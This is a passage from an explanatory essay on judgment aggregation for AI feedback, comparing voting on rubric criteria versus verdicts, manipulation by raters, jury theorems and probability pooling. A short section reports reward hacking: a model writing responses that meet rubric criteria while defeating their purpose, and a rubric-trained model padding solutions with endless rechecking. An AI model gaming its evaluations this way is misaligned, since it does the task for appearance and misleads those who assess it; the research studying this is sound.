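Roy and colleagues study the same problem in rubrics. They warn that a rubric asking only for helpful and factual answers can lead a judge to give high marks to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days. To extract criteria from human preferences instead, they have a model list five to fifteen differences between the preferred and the rejected response in each pair, then merge similar ones. In one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidates to a rubric of 20 criteria.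 They then keep only the criteria on which the preferred response scores higher often enough. This step raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. The researchers compared six ways of producing rubrics, and none was best on every measure.

This test is useful, but it undermines one reason for voting on the premises. It keeps a criterion only if the criterion predicts which response people preferred overall. A developer who uses votes on reasons because she distrusts overall verdicts would still be using those verdicts to select the reasons.

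Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges first vote on which method to use. For a court, this at least makes the choice public. Raters who work separately cannot easily hold such a vote, so the closest equivalent is for the developer to set and publish the premises before collecting any answers.

### Raters who reject the rule

Raters can accept every premise and still reject the rule that connects the premises to the verdict. Dietrich and List allow for this by putting the connecting rule on the agenda, so that people can disagree about it too.

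Suppose rater 1 in the fever example finds the reply accurate and safe but rejects the guide's rule, because she thinks a reply to a worried parent must also be kind and this one is curt. Now all three raters think the reply is unacceptable. But "accurate", "safe" and the guide's rule each have two votes out of three, so the procedure passes a reply that everybody rejects.

How much this matters depends on why the developer consults the raters. In Coyne's extension model, raters stand in for the designers, so the rule belongs to the designers and rater 1 should apply it even if she disagrees with it. When the panel has authority over the system, the developer keeps one of the most contestable decisions for herself if she counts its votes on accuracy and safety but combines them with her own rule. The weights in a rubric are one such rule, and in the version that Qian and colleagues tested,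 a model chose them.

The developer could put the rule to the vote as another premise, but it is unclear what follows if the group rejects it. In classical logic, denying that the reply is acceptable if and only if it is accurate and safe means that exactly one of the two sides is true for this reply. A group that finds the reply accurate and safe but rejects the rule would then have to call the reply unacceptable. Few people who object to a guide mean this. Dietrich and Mongin prefer to read the rule as a claim about what would follow in every case, so that rejecting it leaves the verdict on this reply open. This seems closer to what people mean, but the group then needs another way to reach a verdict.

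They also observe that British and American common-law judges can revise a doctrine in light of a case. Developers can likewise change the guide when raters keep rejecting replies that satisfy it. To notice this, they would need to ask raters for overall verdicts on at least a sample of replies.

### Misreporting a reason

A rater who cares about the verdict can sometimes change it by lying about a premise. In the fever example, rater 3 thinks the reply is safe but inaccurate, and therefore unacceptable. If she answers honestly, the reply passes. If she also calls it unsafe, "safe" loses two votes to one and the group rejects the reply. Rater 2 can get the same result by calling the reply inaccurate.

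| | Votes for "accurate" | Votes for "safe" | Derived verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody is honest | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | acceptable |
| Only rater 3 misreports | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | unacceptable |
| Raters 2 and 3 both misreport | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | unacceptable |

Neither rater needs to know how the others will vote. If a rater only wants the reply to fail, answering no to both questions never works worse than answering honestly, and sometimes works better.

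Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a procedure, which depends on the procedure, from the incentive to do so, which depends on what people want. They find that voting on premises is safe from tactical answers if people are reason-oriented, meaning they care about the group's judgments on the premises. It is not safe if people are outcome-oriented, meaning they care only about the verdict. If everybody is outcome-oriented and answers tactically, voting on the premises produces the same result as voting directly on the verdict.

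When raters are outcome-oriented, the developer therefore gets no better verdict, and the recorded reasons misrepresent what raters believe. The last row of the table labels the reply inaccurate and unsafe, although a majority believes it is accurate and a majority believes it is safe. This is a particular problem for methods like Safe RLHF, which train a cost model on the safety labels. The cost model would learn to penalise advice that most raters consider safe.

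Paid raters often have little reason to care whether a particular reply passes, but members of a public panel on a political topic may care a lot. Raters can also produce the same pattern unintentionally, by giving a reply they dislike low marks on every criterion.

Developers can defend against this by giving the accuracy and safety questions to different people, so that someone who objects to the facts can't vote on safety. They can also avoid telling raters how the answers determine the verdict, although this conflicts with publishing the rule. For the fever guide, they can switch to the veto rule, which is immune to this kind of manipulation because it satisfies independence and monotonicity. But if raters also vote on the guide's rule, and the developer reads "if and only if" in the classical way, the veto rule no longer works. Dietrich and List prove that only dictatorships are then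 immune, provided that the labels must always be complete and consistent and that the votes can settle every question either way.

Replacing human raters with a model removes the motive to misreport, but responses can still score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses designed to do this, and it succeeded 46.4% of the time. Rewriting the criteria reduced the rate to 36.0%. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem in a model trained with Rubrics as Rewards, where the rubric had rewarded visible effort. In 48.1% of its solutions to problems from a 2025 maths competition, the model kept rewriting and rechecking its own steps, often without ever finishing.

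### When the impossibility returns

The premise-based procedure avoids List and Pettit's theorem by keeping independence for the premises but not for the verdict. Dietrich and Mongin asked how restrictive the remaining independence is. They added the modest requirement that the group must accept any proposition, premise or conclusion, that everybody accepts.

With two criteria, majority voting on the premises meets this requirement. If both criteria pass, at least one rater accepted both, so the raters cannot have rejected the response unanimously. With three criteria, every rater can reject a response even though each criterion passes, as the employees' vote on the pay rise showed.

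Other voting rules have the same problem. Dietrich and Mongin show that when two conditions hold, a rule must be a dictatorship on the premises if it treats all the premises and their negations alike, respects unanimity, and always gives complete and consistent labels. The first condition is that some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three premises. The second is that some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its premises are negated. A rubric with three or more criteria that must all pass meets both conditions, because the set made up of its criteria and the verdict "fails" satisfies each one.

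The veto rule avoids this result because it treats a criterion differently from its negation. A rule can no longer avoid the result this way if chains of conditional entailment also lead from every premise to every other. The auxiliary propositions in these chains can be conclusions, so even logically unrelated premises can be connected.

Dietrich and Mongin's second theorem applies even to an ordinary grading scheme. Suppose a guide has three criteria and calls a response excellent if it meets all of them, unusable if it meets none, and adequate otherwise. If a response is not excellent, meeting two criteria entails missing the third. If it is not unusable, missing two entails meeting the third. These entailments connect every favourable answer with every unfavourable one in both directions, and the criteria determine the grade, so the theorem's conditions hold. With three or more raters,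 any rule that decides each criterion separately, respects unanimous judgments about the grade, and always gives complete and consistent answers must copy a single rater.

The usual rules can produce a grade that every rater rejects. Suppose three raters each think the response misses one of three criteria, a different one each time, and all consider it adequate. Under majority voting, it meets all three criteria and is graded excellent. Under the veto rule, it meets none and is graded unusable.

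A developer can respond by dropping the unanimity requirement for the grade. Majority voting on the criteria still gives consistent labels. A developer who trusts raters more on particular points than on overall impressions may accept a grade that none of them would have given. Such a grade is harder to defend if the raters' authority is the reason for consulting them.

Principles written as ordinary conditionals allow more aggregation rules. Dietrich and Mongin consider an agenda whose premises are facts and statements of the form "if these facts hold, this is what should be done". On the everyday reading of "if", rejecting such a statement implies nothing about what should be done. This breaks the chains between the premises, so some rules satisfy independence on the premises and respect unanimity without being dictatorships. Majority voting is still not one of them when a principle depends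 on two or more facts, because enough premises then bear on the same decision for the first two conditions to hold.

The drawback is that some cases get no verdict. If a panel rejects the principle that replies about a child's symptoms should say when to call a doctor, that doesn't settle whether a particular reply should do so. The chatbot still has to reply to the parent, and whether it mentions a doctor will then depend on the developer or the model's existing tendencies.

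## Voting on the verdict, and which procedure is more often right

A developer who only needs a verdict can skip the vote on the criteria. In the conclusion-based procedure, each rater privately weighs the criteria and reaches a verdict. The group then takes a majority vote only on the verdicts, so it takes no position on the criteria. In the fever example, raters 2 and 3 find the reply unacceptable, so it fails by two votes to one, although it would pass if the group voted on accuracy and safety instead.

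Voting only on the verdict avoids List and Pettit's theorem by reducing the agenda to one yes-or-no question. With an odd number of raters, majority voting on that question always produces an answer, and there is no second answer for it to contradict. It also removes the temptation to misreport a reason because, as the philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument*, a rater who wants a reply to fail can't do better than vote against it.

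The two procedures disagree exactly when majority votes on all the questions would contradict each other, so the earlier estimates of that risk apply here too. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* adds an estimate for when we know nothing about how people judge. If every possible distribution of opinion is equally likely, the two verdicts of a large group on a two-criteria question differ 12.5% of the time. On the same assumption, majority preferences among three options form a cycle about half as often.

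### A preference label as a verdict

A developer who asks raters "Which response is better?" and stores only their choices is collecting verdicts. A reward model, rather than a formal vote, usually combines the choices, but neither has access to the raters' reasons.

Suppose the three raters compare the fever reply with a short one that only tells the parent to call a doctor. Rater 1 prefers the longer reply. Rater 2 prefers the short one because the longer one recommends waiting until morning, and rater 3 prefers it because the longer one gives the wrong temperature. The dataset contains two records in which the short reply won and one in which it lost. From these, the reward model may learn to penalise advice to wait, wrong temperatures, temperatures in general, or long replies. The developer can't tell from the records which lesson the raters intended, or that one majority approved of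 the temperature and another approved of the advice.

Voting on the verdict also hides mistakes about the task. A rater who misread the guide and one who applied it correctly to different facts leave the same record. Two raters who agree about the facts but rank the criteria differently also leave the same record.

No guide lists everything that matters, so letting raters weigh the considerations themselves has some benefit. A rater who finds a reply accurate and safe but unbearably curt can still vote against it. But the developer doesn't control how raters weigh the considerations, and she won't know how they do it unless she investigates.

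### Recovering the weights from the choices

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to infer from raters' choices how the raters had weighed their reasons. They took the idea of discretion from law, where a judge has to choose when principles conflict or don't settle a case. They used response pairs that people had already labelled in two safety datasets, 2,354 from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

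For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose which response better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty", or answered "neither". The principles were the statements that had started the public vote in Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-4o's answers stood in for the missing premises and were compared with the human label.

For each pair of responses, the principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different responses, and they are indifferent if none favours either. Conflicts made up only 15–20% of the pairs.

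Even when the principles agreed, raters chose the other response in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, which is too strong, because the raters had never seen these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that were not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which response followed a principle. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus was based on its own judgments.

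When two principles favour different responses, the principle that favours the rater's choice wins. If "avoid harm" favours response A, "be helpful" favours B and the rater picks A, "avoid harm" wins. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle *c* a weight w(*c*) and chose the weights so that σ(w(*c*) − w(*d*)) came as close as possible to the share of conflicts between *c* and *d* that *c* won. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of responses.

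The raters of HH-RLHF gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked near the bottom, which makes sense because Anthropic collected the data to reduce harm. No principle prevailed every time it conflicted with another. One user asked for help inventing work experience for a CV. The rater preferred a reply that questioned the plan over one that offered to fix the CV, although GPT-4o judged the offer more helpful and less threatening.

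The researchers then checked whether models trained on the labels had learned the human raters' priorities. They measured the share of pairs of principles that a model and the raters ranked in opposite orders, so 0% means identical priorities and 100% means reversed ones. On HH-RLHF, two reward models they had trained themselves scored 14% and 21%, and the language models trained with those reward models scored 71% and 44%.

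Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to pass human discretion on to the final system. This doesn't quite follow, because the two language models scored 69% and 39% before the training, so the training had changed little. The researchers also tested the models by asking them which of two responses was better, not by examining what they wrote. The worse model went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, more often than chance, so it probably couldn't do the comparison task. The finding that reward models learned an order of priorities nobody had written down or approved is more convincing.

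### Whether a decision needs shared reasons

Pettit thinks a group that answers for its decisions can't keep its reasons private. List breaks this view into two demands we make of a person, that she can justify what she does and that her justifications fit together from one occasion to the next. Pettit asks the same of groups, so a group has to settle both its reasons and its actions collectively. Otherwise its decisions may express a passing majority mood with no justification. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that citizens should be able to contest a decision by attacking its grounds, which is hard to do if the grounds are private.

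The main reply comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements, in which judges agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. List extends the idea to groups in general. A legislature may agree unanimously to protect a natural habitat although some members care about its beauty, others its wildlife and others its religious significance. They don't need to settle on one reason, since they agree on what to do, and they might not be able to. Trying to could also do harm, because an atheist who supports the policy may object to protecting the habitat as God's creation.

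Both positions have consequences for a chatbot that explains its refusals. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks who it is, and three raters all think the chatbot should refuse. Rater 1 is worried about privacy, rater 2 thinks the chatbot will often name the wrong person, and rater 3 fears that the user is a stalker. Each rater rejects the other two reasons. If the raters vote on each reason, every reason loses two to one and the chatbot names the stranger, which none of the raters wants. If they vote on the verdict, the chatbot refuses. Sunstein's reply looks right so far.

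The user may then ask why, and add that the photograph is of herself. If the reason for refusing was privacy, the chatbot should now answer, but if it was the risk of giving a wrong name, the chatbot should still refuse. The vote on the verdict doesn't settle which it should do. The developer could collect new labels for the follow-up question, but not for every conversation. If the chatbot cites privacy, it gives a reason that most of the raters rejected.

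Votes on verdicts can also produce a set of refusals that nobody could justify. Suppose one rater thinks a chatbot should never state the dose of a medicine, another thinks it should never recommend a brand, and a third has no objection to either. By majority vote, the chatbot will answer a request for either one alone but refuse a request for both. A user could reasonably ask what is wrong with the combination, since none of the raters thinks it is worse than its parts.

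This second case is a strong argument for Pettit, because a chatbot deals with many related requests and users notice when it treats them differently. But his argument doesn't require every reason to be public. List mentions John Rawls's compromise, in which a society agrees on political reasons that people of different outlooks can share and leaves their deeper convictions alone. A chatbot could likewise give a reason only when most of the raters accepted it, and otherwise say that it declines without giving a reason. When raters stand in for a company's designers, the reasons are the company's and it can state them. The problem is greatest when a company presents a panel's verdicts as the public's decision.

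### The Condorcet jury theorem

Neither argument shows which procedure gives correct verdicts more often. That question makes sense only if there is a correct verdict independent of the vote, and there may not be one when a panel has authority to decide. But Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that people on the losing side of a vote often think the group has made a mistake, even if they accept that the decision binds them.

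The usual starting point is Condorcet's theorem of 1785. Suppose an odd number of raters, at least three, answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance of being right, above 50% but below 100%, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single rater, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

For *n* raters, that chance is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

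C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* raters are right. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. If each is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse and larger groups do worse.

The raters don't all have to be equally good, because later versions of the jury theorem require only that their average competence be above ½. These versions also allow for some influence from opinion leaders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes results of this kind as the technical core of arguments that democracy tends to produce good decisions.

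Raters who are good at judging each criterion can be bad at judging the verdict, so the theorem does not show that the majority is probably right about every question on a form. As the earlier calculations showed, raters who are right 65% of the time on each of two criteria accept a response that meets both only 42% of the time. That is worse than a coin toss, so adding more of these raters makes the majority verdict on that response less likely to be right.

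### Three raters and two criteria

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared the two procedures, assuming that Condorcet's conditions hold for each premise. Their example was a tenure decision in which a candidate must be good at both teaching and research. The same formulas apply to a guide that requires a response to be both accurate and safe.

Suppose each of three raters is right about each criterion with probability 0.7, and all their errors are independent. Take a response that is both accurate and safe. A majority is right about accuracy with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and right about safety with the same probability. The premise-based verdict is right only if both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784², or 61%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a rater votes to accept only if she is right about both criteria,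 which happens 49% of the time. A majority then accepts the response, and the verdict is right, 48.5% of the time.

For a response that is accurate but unsafe, voting on the criteria gives the wrong verdict only if the group is right about accuracy and wrong about safety, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.216, or 17%. A single rater would wrongly accept the response 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and a majority of three voting on the verdict would do so 11% of the time. The table shows how often each procedure gives the right verdict. All the figures are new calculations from the formulas in Bovens and Rabinowicz.

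| The response meets | 3 raters vote on the criteria | 3 raters vote on the verdict | 11 raters vote on the criteria | 11 raters vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 61% | 49% | 85% | 47% |
| One criterion | 83% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% | 99% | nearly 100% |

When a response must meet every criterion, voting on the criteria accepts more responses than voting on the verdict, so it is right more often about good responses and wrong more often about bad ones. As in the fever example, a response can have a majority for each criterion without a majority for the verdict, but it can't have a majority for the verdict without a majority for each criterion. When a response needs to meet only one of several criteria, voting on the verdict accepts more instead.

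Which procedure is right more often overall therefore depends on how many responses are good. Suppose the two criteria are independent and there are three raters of this kind. If half of all responses meet each criterion, voting on the criteria gets 80.7% of verdicts right and voting on the verdict gets 80.9%. If 20% meet each criterion, voting on the verdict is right more often, 93% to 90%. If 90% do, voting on the criteria is right more often, 66% to 56%.

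These totals can mislead. In the last case, a developer who passed every response without asking anybody would be right 81% of the time. List gives the example of a medical test that always comes back negative, which is nearly always right about a rare disease but useless. He recommends reporting separately how often a procedure accepts a true conclusion and how often it rejects a false one.

Of 1,000 responses in the last case, 810 meet both criteria, 180 meet one and 10 meet neither. Voting on the criteria rejects about 312 good responses and passes about 31 bad ones, while voting on the verdict rejects about 417 good ones and passes about 21 bad ones. Voting on the criteria therefore keeps about 105 more good responses but passes about ten more bad ones. That is worthwhile unless passing a bad response does more than ten times as much damage as losing a good one, which is almost certainly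 not the case for stylistic faults but may be for instructions that could injure somebody.

More raters usually strengthen the case for voting on the criteria. Suppose each rater is right about each criterion 65% of the time and the response meets both criteria. Three raters who vote on the criteria reach the right verdict 52% of the time, and 101 raters almost always do. If they vote on the verdict instead, three raters are right 38% of the time and 101 raters only about 6%. Adding raters stops making this second procedure worse only when each rater's accuracy exceeds a threshold that List proved, about 71% for two criteria and 93% for ten.

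Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting on the premises was usually more accurate across the cases they examined. Voting on the conclusion did better when the group was small, its members were not very competent and few candidates met the standard. Much AI feedback comes from small groups, so these exceptions matter to developers. The proportion of good responses may matter most, and it varies from one batch to the next.

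### Right for the right reasons

Voting on the verdict does well at rejecting bad responses partly by luck. Suppose a response is accurate but unsafe, and a rater thinks it is inaccurate but safe. She is wrong about both criteria but correctly rejects it. Two wrong judgments can't lead to a correct acceptance, because a response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculated how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure meets this standard when the group is right about both criteria, and the conclusion-based procedure meets it when a majority of the raters are each right about both. With three raters who are right 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons 61% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 49%, whichever criteria the response meets. For a reply that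 is accurate but unsafe, voting on the verdict gives the right answer 89% of the time, but in only a little more than half of those cases are a majority of the raters right about both criteria.

By this standard, voting on the criteria is always at least as good as voting on the verdict. If a majority of raters are right about both criteria, that majority is right about each one, so voting on the criteria succeeds too. It can also succeed when one majority is right about accuracy and a different one is right about safety.

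If a developer uses the verdict only to decide whether to release one reply, a correct rejection is equally useful whether or not the raters' reasons were right. If she trains separate models on the accuracy and safety labels, as Dai and colleagues did with helpfulness and harm, those models will learn the raters' mistakes. A verdict reached for the wrong reasons may also mislead a reward model about the next reply, which might have the fault the raters imagined but not the real one.

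Bovens and Rabinowicz, crediting Peter Pagin, note that voting on the verdict can sometimes give a group more knowledge than voting on the reasons if knowledge is true belief from a reliable method, as reliabilists hold. One might think instead that a group knows something only if it believes it for the right reasons.

### Faults that are easier to notice than to locate

So far the raters have been better at judging the criteria than the verdict. List describes situations in which the reverse is true, such as a committee deciding whether a space shuttle is free of serious risk, which is true only if every component works. An expert may be able to tell that something is wrong without knowing which part is faulty.

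Raters could be in this position with a long rubric. Suppose a response fails one of ten criteria. Each rater has a 60% chance of noticing that something is wrong, and when she does, she marks one criterion as failed. Half the time she marks the right one, and otherwise she picks one of the other nine at random. Three raters who vote on the verdict reject the response 65% of the time. If they vote on each criterion instead, they reject it only when at least two of them mark the same one, which happens about 25% of the time.

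Adding raters widens the gap between the two procedures. Only 30% of the pool name the real fault, so a large group voting on each criterion will almost never have a majority against any of them and will almost always pass the response. List shows that under conditions like these, the conclusion-based procedure approaches perfect accuracy as the group grows. The premise-based procedure approaches always accepting.

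List advises finding out which questions people answer correctly more than half the time and voting on those. This seems right, and a developer can do it if she has a sample of responses whose correct ratings she already knows. Dates and doses are probably easier to judge one at a time, while a confusing or subtly manipulative reply may be easier to recognise as a whole, so the procedure could differ from one part of a rubric to another.

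### Raters who make the same mistakes

The gains from adding raters so far all depend on the raters making different mistakes. Suppose that on each criterion there is a 50% chance that all three raters rely on the same source, such as a misleading web page, and so give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. The table shows new calculations of how often each procedure gives the right verdict under these assumptions.

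| | Vote on the criteria | Vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria met, independent errors | 61% | 49% |
| Both criteria met, shared half the time | 55% | 52% |
| Both criteria met, always shared | 49% | 49% |
| One criterion met, independent errors | 83% | 89% |
| One criterion met, shared half the time | 81% | 82% |
| One criterion met, always shared | 79% | 79% |

As raters share more of their errors, the accuracy of both procedures approaches that of a single rater. If raters share a source half the time, and the shared answers are wrong 30% of the time, the majority on a criterion is right at most 85% of the time, however many raters are hired.

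Agreement rates don't reveal shared mistakes. Two raters who are each right with probability *p* and err independently will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The raters in the Safe RLHF project agreed on safety 66.5% of the time, which under these assumptions would imply that each was right about 79% of the time. But if they tended to make the same errors, they could have agreed as often while being right less often. To find out whether they did, a developer needs some answers she can check independently.

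Panels of language models are a concern because the models learn from much the same text. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) put 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks to three models from different companies. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own over two rounds of debate, and the final answers were put to a majority vote. The models split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits. Majority voting got 74.3% of the questions right, whereas always picking the best available answer would have got 84.3%.

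He and colleagues present the dissenters' success rate as evidence against majority voting, but it isn't evidence on its own. If three voters are each right two-thirds of the time and err independently on yes-or-no questions, the dissenter in a two-to-one split is right a third of the time, yet majority voting is still the best rule.

The stronger evidence of shared errors is that no model was right on 15.7% of the questions. Three independent voters who are each right two-thirds of the time would have almost the same majority accuracy, 74%, but would all be wrong on only about 4% of the questions. The difference may come from shared training, from some questions being hard for every model, or from the models reading each other's answers before the final vote.

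When He and colleagues let another language model read the debates and overrule the majority, the results were worse than with no intervention. They did better with a small statistical classifier that used features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter had held its position and offered new arguments. Of the classifier's reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer. The classifier was not fully independent of language models, since eight of its 22 inputs came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.

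*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons a larger role. Its method splits each model's solution into steps and merges the steps that match, forming a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each divergence, an auditing model compares the evidence for the branches and picks the better-supported one. Like the premise-based procedure, the method looks at the steps before the answer, but it does not count the number of models behind a step as evidence by itself.

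The auditing method beat majority voting on the final answers by an average of about 3.2 percentage points across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the models. When the majority was wrong and a dissenter was right, it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on a set of school maths problems and in 82% on a set of competition problems. Majority voting scores zero on such cases by definition, so the average gain is the fairer measure. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and solved less than a quarter of the competition problems even with the auditing method. These experiments don't show whether larger models would share more errors or fewer.

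## Averages, supermajorities and other ways out

Voting only on the criteria, or only on the verdict, avoids the contradiction because the group no longer takes a separate majority vote on every question. List and Pettit sort the other ways out by the condition each one gives up. A group can rely on its members' opinions converging, give one person the final say, or leave some questions open. They dismiss as unattractive the options of tolerating contradictions and of accepting premises without accepting what follows from them. Other researchers have proposed rules for finding the consistent set of answers closest to what the members said. A developer can also drop the assumption, shared by all these options, that a label has to be a yes or a no.

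### Keeping the shares

In the fever example, the soft labels are 2/3 for "accurate", 2/3 for "safe" and 1/3 for "acceptable". The majority labels contradict the guide, but these shares make sense as probabilities. If the developer picks one of the three raters at random and copies that rater's sheet, each share is the probability that the copy has that label, and the copy always follows the guide because every rater's sheet does.

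The same is true of any panel that follows the guide. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) uses *x*, *y*, *z* and *u* for the fractions of a jury that accept both premises, only the first, only the second, and neither. The conclusion's share is then *x*, and the premises' shares are *x* + *y* and *x* + *z*. The four fractions add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the four consistent sheets. The verdict's share therefore can't exceed either criterion's share or fall below the sum of the two criteria's shares minus 1. In the fever example the verdict's share equals that minimum, 1/3, so the raters' objections overlap as little as the totals allow.

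Averaging also works if the raters report probabilities. Suppose rater A gives a reply 0.9 for accurate, 0.8 for safe and 0.7 for acceptable, and rater B gives it 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. Each set is coherent because it satisfies

*a* + *s* − 1 ≤ *v* ≤ *a* and *v* ≤ *s*

where *a*, *s* and *v* are the probabilities of "accurate", "safe" and "acceptable". These inequalities involve only sums, so if they hold for every rater, they hold for the average, which here is 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The developer can also give rater A more weight than rater B, as long as the weights are the same for every question. If she relies on A for the criteria and on B for the verdict, she gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which is incoherent because the verdict must be at least 0.7.

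According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, two kinds of condition, independence and respect for agreement among the members, lead to averaging when a group combines probabilities and to dictatorship when it combines yes-or-no judgments. The impossibility theorems therefore arise partly from requiring yes-or-no answers.

The survey *Opinion Pooling* covers multiplicative alternatives to averaging probabilities, such as taking their geometric mean and rescaling. If two raters give "accurate" 0.9 and 0.4, their average is 0.65 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.71. Geometric pooling is unsuitable for yes-or-no answers, because anything that one rater rules out gets a probability of zero. In the fever example, at least one rater rules out each of the four consistent sheets, so all four get zero.

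A soft label is also not the probability that a reply is accurate. Suppose half of all replies are accurate and each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If two of three raters call a reply accurate, the probability that it is accurate is 70%. If 200 of 300 do, it is almost certainly accurate, but the soft label is 2/3 in both cases.

### Multiplying separate scores

Suppose a developer trains one model to predict the share of raters who will call a reply accurate and another to predict the share who will call it safe. Both predict 2/3 for the fever reply. If she multiplies the two predictions to estimate the share who will find the reply acceptable, she gets 4/9, but the correct figure is 1/3.

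Multiplying the shares assumes that raters who call the reply accurate are as likely as anybody else to call it safe. In the fever example, only one of the two raters who call it accurate also calls it safe, so the correct calculation is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. When 2/3 of raters accept each of two criteria, the share who accept both can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. If 90% of raters accept each of ten criteria, the product is about 35%, but the share who accept all ten could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

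Improving the two models won't fix this, because their training data lack the necessary information. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* proposes a premise-based method for probabilities. The group first combines its members' probabilities for basic events, and the results then constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. In the fever example, those results constrain the verdict's share but don't determine it. The developer could train a third model on the verdicts, but its predictions might be incoherent with those of the other two. A better option is a single model that predicts the share of raters who will hand in each of the four possible sheets. Adding up the relevant shares gives coherent labels for all three questions.

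### Rounding the shares

If the developer rounds the averages 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 at one half, she gets yes, yes and no. This is equivalent to majority voting and produces the same contradiction.

Raising the cut-off does not help if she rounds each question separately. Suppose she answers yes at 90%. A reply that is accurate with probability 90% and safe with probability 90% may be acceptable with a probability of only 80%. She has answered yes to both criteria, so 80% must be enough for "acceptable". It must then be enough for "accurate" too, because if a reply is certain to be safe, its probability of being acceptable equals its probability of being accurate. The same reasoning applies to "safe". Repeating the argument lowers the cut-off from 80% to 60%, then to 20%, and then to zero, where she would have to pass replies that are certain to be unacceptable. Only a cut-off of 100% avoids this.

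Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, prove more generally that, except in limiting cases, no rule for turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs meets four plausible requirements. The result follows directly from the version of Arrow's theorem for judgments. With soft labels, a rule that rounds each share separately also aggregates the raters' answers and treats all raters alike, so the theorems about aggregation apply to it. With a cut-off of 100%, it is the veto rule.

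The lottery paradox raises the same problem. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who believes anything that is at least 99% likely will believe that each particular ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) studies groups whose members report probabilities but who need a yes-or-no position, as when several models each estimate the chance that a reply is safe and a filter has to release or block it. Impossibility results of the same kind hold for these groups on certain agendas.

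A developer who trains a reward model on soft labels may never need to round them. Filtering requires a definite answer, but usually only one, so the developer can round the verdict's share and leave the other two as they are.

### Averaging over raters or over criteria first

The order of combining decides the verdict in the fever example, but it makes no difference if the developer scores each yes as 1 and each no as 0, weights the two criteria equally and averages at every step.

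| | Accurate | Safe | Score across criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average across raters | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last cell is 2/3 whether she averages its row or its column. In general, let sᵢⱼ be rater *i*'s mark on criterion *j*, wⱼ the weight of criterion *j*, and *n* the number of raters. Then

(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼsᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ · (1/*n*) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ

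Averaging the raters' weighted totals gives the same result as averaging their scores on each criterion and then applying the weights, because both methods add up the same products in a different order. A rubric with fixed weights therefore cannot produce a doctrinal paradox as long as the developer keeps the scores as numbers.

The identity no longer holds once there is a pass mark. If a reply needs 0.6 to pass, raters 2 and 3 fail it, so it fails by two votes to one even though its average score of 2/3 is enough to pass. The same thing can happen when the developer counts criteria instead of averaging marks. Suppose a reply must meet at least two of three criteria. Two of five raters accept all three, and the other three raters accept only one criterion each, a different one each time. Every criterion then has three votes out of five, but three raters would fail the reply. This is the Ostrogorski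 paradox, which dates from 1902. Grandi shows that it has the same structure as the discursive dilemma. According to List, one difference is that the Ostrogorski paradox does not explicitly involve logical links between the questions. A rubric does have such a link, because its pass mark determines which combinations of criteria pass a reply.

A veto also makes the result depend on the order of averaging. If a reply scores zero whenever it misses a criterion, the three raters' scores for the fever reply are 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 1/3. If a developer instead averages each criterion across raters first, neither average is zero, so the veto never applies and the reply scores 2/3.

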